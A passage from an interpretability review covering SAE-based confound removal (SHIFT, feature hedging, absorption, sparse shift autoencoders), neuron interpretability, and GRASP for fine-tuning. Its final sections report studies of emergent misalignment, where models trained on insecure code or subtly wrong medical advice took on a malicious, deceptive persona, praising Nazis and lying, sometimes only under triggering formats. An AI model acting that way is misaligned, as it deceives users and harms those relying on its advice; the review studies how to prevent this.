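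Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. In one version of CLIP, replacing the contributions of the attention heads associated with location with their averages raised worst-group accuracy from about 48% to 73%, with no further training.

This is good evidence that a person can use descriptions of a network's parts to remove a confound. But CLIP learned to associate birds with backgrounds from ordinary captioned pictures rather than an ambiguous set, and many waterbirds in those pictures surely appear on land. The researchers also knew the background was the confound when they picked the heads.

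More recent work with SAEs on images gives weaker evidence. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on an aircraft classifier's activations and ablated eight features, but did not build a confound into the data. Some features responded to recognisable parts such as windows, while others mixed a part with a type of aircraft. One responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, so ablating it could not cleanly remove either concept. Sharma trained the SAE only on pictures from the classifier's own dataset, whereas Pythia's SAEs had learned from general text.

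### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them might generalise better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes.

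For most tests, they simulated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on test data that differed from the training data.

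Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to SHIFT. On three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, they had one language model describe the eight main features and another rank them by relevance. They told the ranking model how the test data would differ. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the data changed.

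Irrelevant features were therefore not the main problem. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A judge would not have prevented this failure, since it would rightly have kept the feature.

### Does this count against SHIFT?

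Marks responds to such results by arguing that researchers had little reason to expect interpretability to help in these settings, because ordinary training is hard to beat when a developer has representative data with reliable labels. Interpretability should be more useful when the developer cannot get such data, for example when every professor in the available data is a man.

This is a strong reply to the accuracy comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues did not build any of their datasets so that a confound fitted every label. On the ambiguous set, an ordinary probe would also look excellent by their usual method, because the validation data would contain only male professors and female nurses. An SAE probe trained on the same labels could rely on gender just as easily. SHIFT improves the classifier because a person removes the gender-related features, a step that most of the 2025 tests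 did not include.

Two of the findings do matter for SHIFT. The first is that a feature can match its description on familiar text and fail elsewhere, as the "living room" feature did. A developer who has only the ambiguous set cannot check for this. The second is that finding an unsuspected confound, as SHIFT can, does not always require an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could have learned this from an ordinary probe, which was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens from The Pile.

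The same method would probably expose gender in the biographies probe, which should give high scores to words like "she". It would work less well for a probe that relied on several confounds, or on a weak confound alongside a clear target. An ordinary probe gives each word a single score, so the highest-scoring words mostly reflect the concept it relies on most, whereas an SAE can show each concept separately. SCR has not tested this advantage, because each of its tasks has a single confound that the researchers chose in advance.

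## Do sparse autoencoders keep correlated concepts apart?

A sparse autoencoder can show two concepts separately only if its dictionary has a feature for each. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so when two concepts often occur together, a feature that mixes them may do better than separate ones.

### How one feature comes to serve two concepts

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the simplest case, an SAE with one feature and a network with two concepts. They found that the feature often pointed partly along each concept's direction, which they called feature hedging. A short calculation shows how strong the mixture should be.

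Suppose that the concepts lie along perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each of length one. In the training text, f₁ occurs alone with probability p and together with f₂ with probability q, while f₂ never occurs without f₁. For example, f₁ could be "woman" and f₂ "nurse", in a collection of text that mentions no male nurses. The SAE's only feature has the direction

v = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

where θ is its tilt away from f₁ towards f₂. The feature reconstructs an activation x as (x · v)·v, which leaves a squared error of |x|² − (x · v)². For a woman who isn't a nurse, x = f₁ and the error is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ. For a nurse, x = f₁ + f₂ and the error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², which simplifies to 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is therefore

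p·sin²θ + q·(1 − sin 2θ)

Its derivative with respect to θ is p·sin 2θ − 2q·cos 2θ, which is zero when

tan 2θ = 2q/p

At θ = 0 the derivative is −2q, so if the two concepts ever occur together, a small tilt lowers the error and a pure "woman" feature is not the best choice. If half of the women are nurses (p = q), the best tilt lowers the average error by 62%.

| Share of women who are nurses | Tilt θ | Weight of "nurse" relative to "woman" |
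|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6° | 0.01 |
| 20% | 13.3° | 0.24 |
| 50% | 31.7° | 0.62 |
| 75% | 40.3° | 0.85 |
| 100% | 45° | 1 |

In the last row, the two concepts merge completely. This row corresponds to an SAE trained only on the ambiguous set, where every woman is a nurse. The first row is closer to general text, where most women have nothing to do with nursing, so an SAE gains little by including nursing in a feature for women.

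The formula leaves out the SAE's bias and sparsity penalty, but it fits the experiment. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the case in the second row, and the weight of f₂ was about a quarter of the weight of f₁. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because f₂ occurred only when f₁ did, so including it never made the SAE's feature active more often.

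They also tried looser relations between the concepts:

- With f₂ present in 20% of the inputs that contained f₁ and 10% of the others, the feature mixed the concepts under a weak sparsity penalty and learned f₁ cleanly under a strong one.
- With those two percentages swapped, the feature included a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty didn't remove it.
- With independent concepts, the feature learned f₁ cleanly. The SAE's bias, which it adds to every reconstruction, took on a small amount of f₂ instead.

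### What happens when someone ablates a mixed feature

Someone inspecting a feature tilted by 31.7° would probably label it "woman", since it is active for every woman in the text. Ablating it subtracts (x · v)·v from each activation x. The table shows what would remain along the two directions, assuming the feature has no activation threshold.

| Person | Before (woman, nurse) | After (woman, nurse) |
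|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (−0.17, 0.28) |
| Woman in another job | (1, 0) | (0.28, −0.45) |
| Male nurse | (0, 1) | (−0.45, 0.72) |

The ablation removes most of the difference between women and men, but it also removes 72% of the nursing signal from female nurses and only 28% from male nurses. This leaves male nurses with a stronger nursing signal than female nurses. LEACE had a similar side effect in the earlier example where gender and profession agreed 90% of the time.

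### What a wider dictionary repairs

Hedging happens because the dictionary has no feature left for the second concept. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it recovered both concepts perfectly under both positive and negative correlation, even with the weak sparsity penalty.

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so the team measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old features had also been representing concepts that lacked their own features, their directions should shift as the new features came to represent those concepts. The team measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

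They tested SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 features. Hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell steeply as the number of features grew but never reached zero. In one example, they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature responded to style sheets in the code of web pages, and the old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. The old feature had presumably been representing both.

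Making an SAE wider cannot separate concepts that always occur together in its training text. If every woman in the text were a nurse and every nurse a woman, separate features for the two concepts would each need a strength of 1 to reconstruct the activation for a nurse, a total of 2. A single feature along the diagonal between them would reconstruct it equally well with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). An SAE that penalises total strength will therefore merge the concepts, however many spare features it has.

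A wide SAE can also mix concepts if training allows too few of its features to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an SAE with an average of 1.8 active features, trained on artificial data in which an average of two out of five concepts were present at once. When one concept was correlated with the other four, the features for those four absorbed part of it, and they absorbed more as the correlation grew. The features did not mix concepts when there was no correlation.

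### Absorption, the opposite problem

Widening the dictionary can worsen another defect, feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. For example, an SAE might have a feature for American cities that does not activate on New York or Detroit, because each of those cities has its own feature. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept occurs only when the general one does. Such hierarchies are common. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that builds both correlations and hierarchies into artificial activations, gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a dog, which is an animal.

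The sparsity penalty causes absorption by favoring fewer active features. Representing New York with separate "city" and "New York" features requires both to be active. If the "New York" feature's direction includes "city", the "city" feature can stay inactive without any loss of accuracy.

For SHIFT, this matters when the specific feature looks relevant to the task. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for women and a feature for midwives that includes the female direction. A person would ablate the general feature but might keep the one for midwives, because it represents a medical profession. But the general feature is inactive for midwives, so ablating it would leave their gender in the activations. If the specific feature were for "Mrs", the person would probably ablate both.

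Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few hundred features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. Chanin and colleagues point out that each of these inner groups is in effect a narrow SAE, so it suffers more from hedging. Absorption and hedging push a general feature in opposite directions, and in artificial data the team could nearly cancel them by giving the inner group less weight. This worked less well when the specific concepts occurred at different rates.

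On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved TPP and several other scores. But SCR improved as the inner groups gained weight, even though that should increase hedging. The researchers do not fully understand why. This makes the lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR in SAEBench weaker evidence that they separate correlated concepts better.

### A test with known correlations

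Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured the effect of correlation in real language models. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with four labelled concepts:

- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is in the active voice and present tense, positive, and about science. The team could control how often "positive" and "science" occurred together by changing how many positive science sentences they included. They then trained probes and several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

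Each SAE was scored by finding the feature whose strength correlated best with each concept on the training sentences, then measuring how well that feature's strength correlated with the same concept on the test sentences. Ideally, this score would be high and would not change as the concepts became more correlated in the training sentences.

Probes scored best until the correlation reached 0.9, but their scores were steady only up to 0.5. For two evenly balanced yes-or-no concepts, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree in 75% of cases, and 0.9 means 95%. This roughly fits Klein's results on natural text, where probes relied on the confound much more at 90% agreement than at 70%. Probes have an advantage here because they learn from concept labels, while SAEs don't. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

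SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. This is encouraging for SHIFT, whose SAEs never depended on the ambiguous set. The correlation in general text is what matters for SHIFT, and it can be low even for a strong stereotype. If 1% of women and 0.1% of men in a balanced collection were nurses, more than 90% of the nurses would be women, but the correlation between "nurse" and "woman" would be only about 0.06.

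### What paired inputs add

One type of SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder, kept a steady score up to a correlation of 1.0. It trains on the difference between the activations of two inputs instead of on the activations themselves. Whatever the two inputs have in common cancels out, and the SAE has to represent what changed using as few features as possible.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, where x = (1·T, 2·N), a female nurse is at (1, 2) and a male professor is at (−1, −2). The difference between them is (2, 4), which mixes profession and gender. If someone rewrites the nurse's biography with "he", the new version is at (1, −2), and the difference between the two versions is (0, 4), which is only gender. An SAE trained on both kinds of difference can represent the gender difference with a gender feature alone, and the mixed difference with that feature and one for profession.

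*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains why this matters for editing a network. If a method recovers the right concepts only as unknown linear mixtures, a probe could still read every concept from the mixtures, but pushing the activations along any one mixture might change all the concepts at once. Undoing the mixing directly would require pairs of inputs that differ in just one concept, for every concept. Sparse shift autoencoders are meant to work with pairs that differ in several concepts, because the sparsest explanation of many different changes should use the true concepts.

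Mueller and colleagues note that no method, including sparse autoencoders, can separate concepts that always coincide without further assumptions, although a couple of examples where the concepts occur apart may be enough in theory. Their pairs were random sentences from the training data, so if "positive" and "science" had always occurred together, every pair would have differed in both or in neither, and one merged feature would have been the sparsest explanation.

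One possible reason for the steady score is that the correlation may still have left positive sentences outside science. The team's description of the data suggests that science sentences became more positive while sentiment stayed evenly distributed in the other domains. If so, comparing positive sentences about fantasy and news with neutral ones would have isolated sentiment.

The score could also fail to reveal that a feature has merged two concepts. On test data where two balanced yes-or-no concepts are independent, a feature that responds equally to both still has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If the scores were already well below 1 when the training concepts were uncorrelated, a merged feature might not have lowered them much.

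The types of SAE are also harder to compare because the sparse shift autoencoders used the model's final layer, while the others used a middle one. The researchers acknowledge this and say that in early trials the other types usually did worse on the final layer.

Examples of generated text suggest that complete correlation did cause mixing in ordinary SAEs. The team gave Pythia the opening "It has been found that" and strengthened its feature for positive sentiment. With an SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences, the model continued with "the most important part of the process". With one trained on fully correlated sentences, it produced more technical text about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system, which was not obviously more positive.

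Random pairs of the ambiguous biographies would add nothing, because any two people differ in both gender and profession or in neither. Useful pairs come from editing a text, as Klein did when swapping pronouns and names.

### Features that track one concept but change several

In the generated sentences, most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. As a probe was allowed to use more features, its accuracy typically stopped improving at about ten, though with SAEs of the original type it was still improving at 50. Ablating only the best feature for gender would therefore probably leave much of the gender information in place. SHIFT partly avoids this problem by going through every influential feature.

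Mueller and colleagues then tested whether features that respond to one concept also affect only that concept. They steered each concept's best feature by setting it to five times its maximum on the training sentences while the model ran. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of each concept changed, where the log-odds of a probability P is log(P/(1 − P)).

Selectivity here is the change in the target concept divided by the sum of the changes in all unrelated concepts. At a selectivity of 1, the target changes as much as all the unrelated concepts combined. The table gives the averages for SAEs trained on sentences with a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 between two of the concepts.

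| Type of SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These numbers are low, but less extreme than they look, because each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "passive voice". At a selectivity of 0.25, the target still changes roughly twice as much as the average unrelated value, and at 0.84 about seven times as much.

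Correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't explain the side effects. Selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons, so hedging is unlikely to be the main cause. A feature can respond to only one concept in the input and still change the model's later computations in several ways.

The team also expected features to interact more when the training concepts were strongly correlated, but found almost no interaction. Steering two features at once changed the log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone. The separate changes explained at least 98% of the variance in the joint ones for every type of SAE, even at a correlation of 0.9. Two features can therefore act independently of each other and still both affect the same unrelated concept.

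### What this means for ablation

If these results carry over to ablation, a feature that looks entirely gender-related to someone using SHIFT could also help the model recognize nurses, and the user would have no way to see this. Mueller and colleagues also tried picking features by their estimated effect on a probe, which is closer to how SHIFT ranks them. These features had larger effects and were slightly less selective.

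The additivity makes side effects easier to predict, but small ones can accumulate. If ablating each of 55 features lowered the log-odds of "nurse" by 0.1, ablating all of them would lower the log-odds by 5.5, enough to reduce a classifier's confidence from 99.6% to 50%. Side effects in opposite directions would cancel.

A developer could measure each feature's side effects in advance and add them up, but not with the ambiguous set. On that set, weakening the nursing signal and weakening the gender signal both lower the probability of the correct label. To tell them apart, the developer would need a separate probe for each concept, and those probes need data in which the concepts vary independently.

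Ablation probably has smaller side effects than this experiment. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which is where most features already are on most inputs, whereas setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. SHIFT also nearly matched the oracle on the biographies after retraining, which suggests that the damage can be minor.

The evidence for additivity is also narrow, since it comes from short generated sentences and two small models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task, but steered it towards a third, unrelated task when added together. A single vector could also steer towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that networks can combine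 directions in very non-linear ways, but not that they usually do so with SAE features. This is still a reason to test a set of ablations together before relying on the sum of their separate effects.

### Are neurons readable after all?

If SAE training can merge concepts, ablating the network's own neurons may be better than ablating SAE features. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. But in several studies from late 2026, researchers argue that neurons are much easier to interpret than previously thought.

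In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

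*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, a passage about nurses is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about women. The researchers also found some neurons that really do have several unrelated functions.

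*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two otherwise unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description based only on the inputs did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

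All of this weakens the original reason for giving up on neurons. But the studies mostly test whether neurons combine unrelated concepts, while SHIFT needs neurons that separate related ones. In Cammarata's account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Smaller networks have neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. By the same process, a neuron for nurses might extend to women in hospitals. It would count as representing one concept and a related extension of it, but ablating it would affect both the target and the confound.

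This would fit what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, where the neurons most involved in gender also helped with profession. But the recent studies examine much larger models, and only neurons in the feed-forward layers.

### Would a neuron version of SHIFT work now?

Arora and colleagues found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on the grammar task that Marks and colleagues had used. That is few enough for a person to inspect, and similar to the 67 features in the original experiment.

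Estimates for ordinary text are far higher. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction loss within 2.9% of normal. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover every neuron a model needs to predict the next word, and a profession classifier probably depends on far fewer. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

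The inspection itself now looks feasible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for detecting harmful text, based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and what they added to the output. This selection needed no labelled examples and is close to what the judge does in SHIFT. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

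A bigger obstacle for the biographies is that feed-forward neurons don't cover the whole network. In Pythia, ablating just ten features of the word embeddings worked almost as well as ablating all 55 features. The embedding of "she" is in the activations before any feed-forward neuron runs, and part of it can pass unchanged through the later layers to the classifier. Ablating neurons wouldn't remove that part, so a neuron version of SHIFT would need another way to edit the embeddings, such as an SAE for that one stage.

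## Can a confound be kept out during fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a small set of examples to teach it a task. Each example contains a text that the model should learn to write, and this text serves as a label. If the texts share something besides the task, the model can learn that too.

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

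*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as a confounding problem. The target is writing insecure code, the task the examples teach. The confound is a malicious persona that hides flaws on purpose. Every training example fits both, so the data are ambiguous between them. The paper's method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), tries to keep the persona out of the model without anyone naming or labelling it.

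### Fine-tuning twice

GRASP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves each of the network's weight matrices W as it is and learns a correction ΔW to add to it. Any such correction is a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads how far the incoming activations point along v and writes a proportional amount along u. The vectors u and v have length one and are called singular vectors. The number σ, the singular value, is the strength of the part, and the strongest part comes first. GRASP then works in four steps:

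1. Fine-tune the model normally on the whole dataset.
2. For each weight matrix, compute u₁ and v₁, and treat this strongest part as the confound.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and keep only these vectors.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, but remove the confound's part from every gradient.

The gradient g is a matrix that determines how a training step changes the weights. In the last step, GRASP replaces it with

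g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁)·u₁v₁ᵀ

The main cost is the extra round of fine-tuning.

### Why the strongest part might be the confound

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the gradient from example i has a contribution from the confound and a contribution from the target. With N for the confound, as before, this is

gᵢ = aᵢ·u_N v_Nᵀ + M + ξᵢ

They make three assumptions about these terms:

- The confound is coherent. Its directions u_N and v_N are the same in every example, and only its strength aᵢ varies, around an average of a.
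- The target is complex. Its average contribution M is spread about evenly over r parts, so none of them is stronger than ‖M‖/√r, where ‖M‖ is the overall size of M. The remainder ξᵢ varies between examples with a typical size of at most τ, and averages out.
- The confound is surprising. Its strength a is much greater than ‖M‖, and much greater than τ/√n, where n is the number of examples.

The third assumption relies on the fact that training changes a model most where its predictions were wrong. A coding model can already write code, but nothing in its earlier training would lead it to act as a malicious programmer when asked for code. Safety training makes that persona even less likely.

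Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

|u₁ · u_N| × |v₁ · v_N| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(a√r) − O(τ/(a√n))

The left side is 1 if GRASP finds the confound's directions exactly and 0 if it misses either of them completely. The guarantee improves as the confound gets stronger or the target becomes more varied. The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The table shows the average weight change in a small invented example. Each column is an input to the matrix, and each row is an output.

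| | Reads malice | Reads database code | Reads login code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes malice | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes database flaws | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Writes login flaws | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The strongest part is the 6, so GRASP finds the confound exactly. In the second round it deletes the top-left number from every gradient and leaves the two kinds of flaw alone. The bound guarantees an alignment of only 0.33 here (a = 6, r = 2, ‖M‖ = √8), because it allows for the worst possible overlap between target and confound. For the bound to guarantee 0.9, the confound would have to be 20 times as strong as any single part of the target.

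### Blocking a change without deleting the concept

Concept erasure also removes anything useful that the original model did with the erased direction, whereas GRASP only stops fine-tuning from adding to the model's use of that direction. Suppose the original model already has a 3 in the top-left cell, which helps it recognise malware, and ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 9. Ablating the "malice" direction from the output would remove all 9, while GRASP would hold the cell at 3.

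But GRASP protects only that one cell, so training can still change the rest of the top row, and the model could learn to write malice whenever it reads database code. The popular optimiser AdamW could also let some of the blocked change back in, because it rescales gradients before applying them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in one of their models. The blocked part's size relative to the whole weight change fell from an average of 0.718 to 0.015, so little of the blocked change got back in.

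### Insecure code

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then answered eight general questions 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, counted two ways, one of which leaves out incoherent answers. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 new coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code, so a higher number means it learned the target better. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

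| Method | Misaligned, coherent only | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, SAE features | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

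CAFT (concept ablation fine-tuning) resembles SHIFT, but ablates the unwanted directions while the model trains, so someone has to identify them first. The "labelled direction" method blocks gradients as GRASP does, but takes its direction from answers that a judge has sorted into aligned and misaligned. It suppressed misalignment for one epoch, but the misalignment then returned, apparently because the model learned to represent the persona in other directions.

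GRASP eliminated the misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's score on the task, which was writing insecure code. The original model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so it is stricter to count only the increase from fine-tuning, of which GRASP kept 97%. The 59.1% misalignment rate for ordinary fine-tuning overstates the problem, since most of those answers must have been incoherent. Among coherent answers, GRASP reduced misalignment from 4% to zero.

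Eight general questions are also a weak test of whether the persona is gone. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the same kind of questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt required answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data. A model trained with GRASP might pass this harder test, but the zeros in the table don't show that it would.

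### Medical and financial advice

The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. One dataset had 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. The other had 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, of which 70% leaned politically right and 30% were neutral. This slant was the confound, and it could affect what the model writes about subjects such as immigration and gun control.

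| Method | Misaligned answers | Medical task (0–5) | Political lean (0 left, 1 right) | Financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

Both ablation methods used directions that GRASP had found, so comparing them with GRASP tests whether blocking gradients is better than removing activations. In the medical experiment, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without affecting the task score, which measures how closely the model follows the instruction to give subtly wrong advice. Ablation after training reduced misalignment slightly more but halved the task score, and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with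 10 for GRASP. The fivefold reduction is based on few misaligned answers, roughly 22 before GRASP and four after.

In the financial experiment, GRASP reduced the rightward drift from 0.137 to 0.061. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial content with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning, but all the fine-tuned models gave less substantial advice than the original, which did better on both measures. The result is therefore poor evidence that GRASP preserves what fine-tuning is meant to teach, because by this measure the model hadn't learned it. GRASP may have only undone part of the fine-tuning, although it reversed more of the political drift (55%) than of the loss in content (24%). A useful comparison would be to block a weaker part of the weight change instead of the strongest.

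### Is the confound really simpler and more surprising?

The measured weight changes fit the assumptions only roughly. The strongest part made up 60.2% of the squared size of the change in the medical experiment and 63.4% in the financial one. If that part is the confound, it was about 1.2 to 1.3 times as strong as everything else combined, but the assumptions require it to be much stronger. It was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the next part, respectively. At those ratios, the bound guarantees an alignment of only about 0.13 and 0.29, even without noise. The true alignment could be far higher, as in the small example, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

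Other work supports parts of this account. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which a LoRA correction with a single part was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so the persona can be very simple. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) found that specialised training had changed a publicly released medical model along many directions, as the complexity assumption requires.

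But a dominant direction can just as easily be the target as the confound. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest parts of a weight change correspond to whatever fine-tuning taught, including ordinary skills and habits such as solving maths problems and using emoji. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image model CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds. A language model judged most of the singular vectors of the weight change to be about the subject of the training, with descriptions such as "alpine flowers". *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA often adds strong new directions to a model's weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not, so a prominent new direction might come from the training method.

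Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. They point out that the bound guarantees nothing when the assumptions fail, and regard this as a strength. But GRASP still removes the strongest part in that case, with no warning that this part may be the target. They suggest that a developer could inspect the part before removing it, which would bring back the human judgement that SHIFT requires.

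### When GRASP would remove the target

The biographies probe is one such case. In the two-dimensional example, its weights are a matrix with a single row, so the weight change has only one part, along (1, 2), which mixes profession and gender. With that direction blocked, the probe would learn nothing useful in the second round of training, just as it would learn nothing useful after LEACE. GRASP needs a task whose weight change has many parts, and writing text is more likely to be one than answering a yes-or-no question.

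Stereotypes are also a bad fit for the surprise assumption. A language model trained on a lot of web text already associates nurses with women, so learning to rely on that link might take only a small change.

Even in text generation, the target may be the simpler concept. For *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created a dataset of maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Suppose capital letters produce one part of the weight change, with a strength of 8, while Spanish produces two parts, vocabulary and grammar, with a strength of 3 each. GRASP would then remove the capital letters and keep the Spanish. This would suit a developer who wanted Spanish, but not one who wanted capital letters in English.

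### Naming the confound in the prompt

These two developers can use inoculation prompting to get different models. Each adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they don't want, then leaves it out when using the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained it with "You always capitalize your responses" instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

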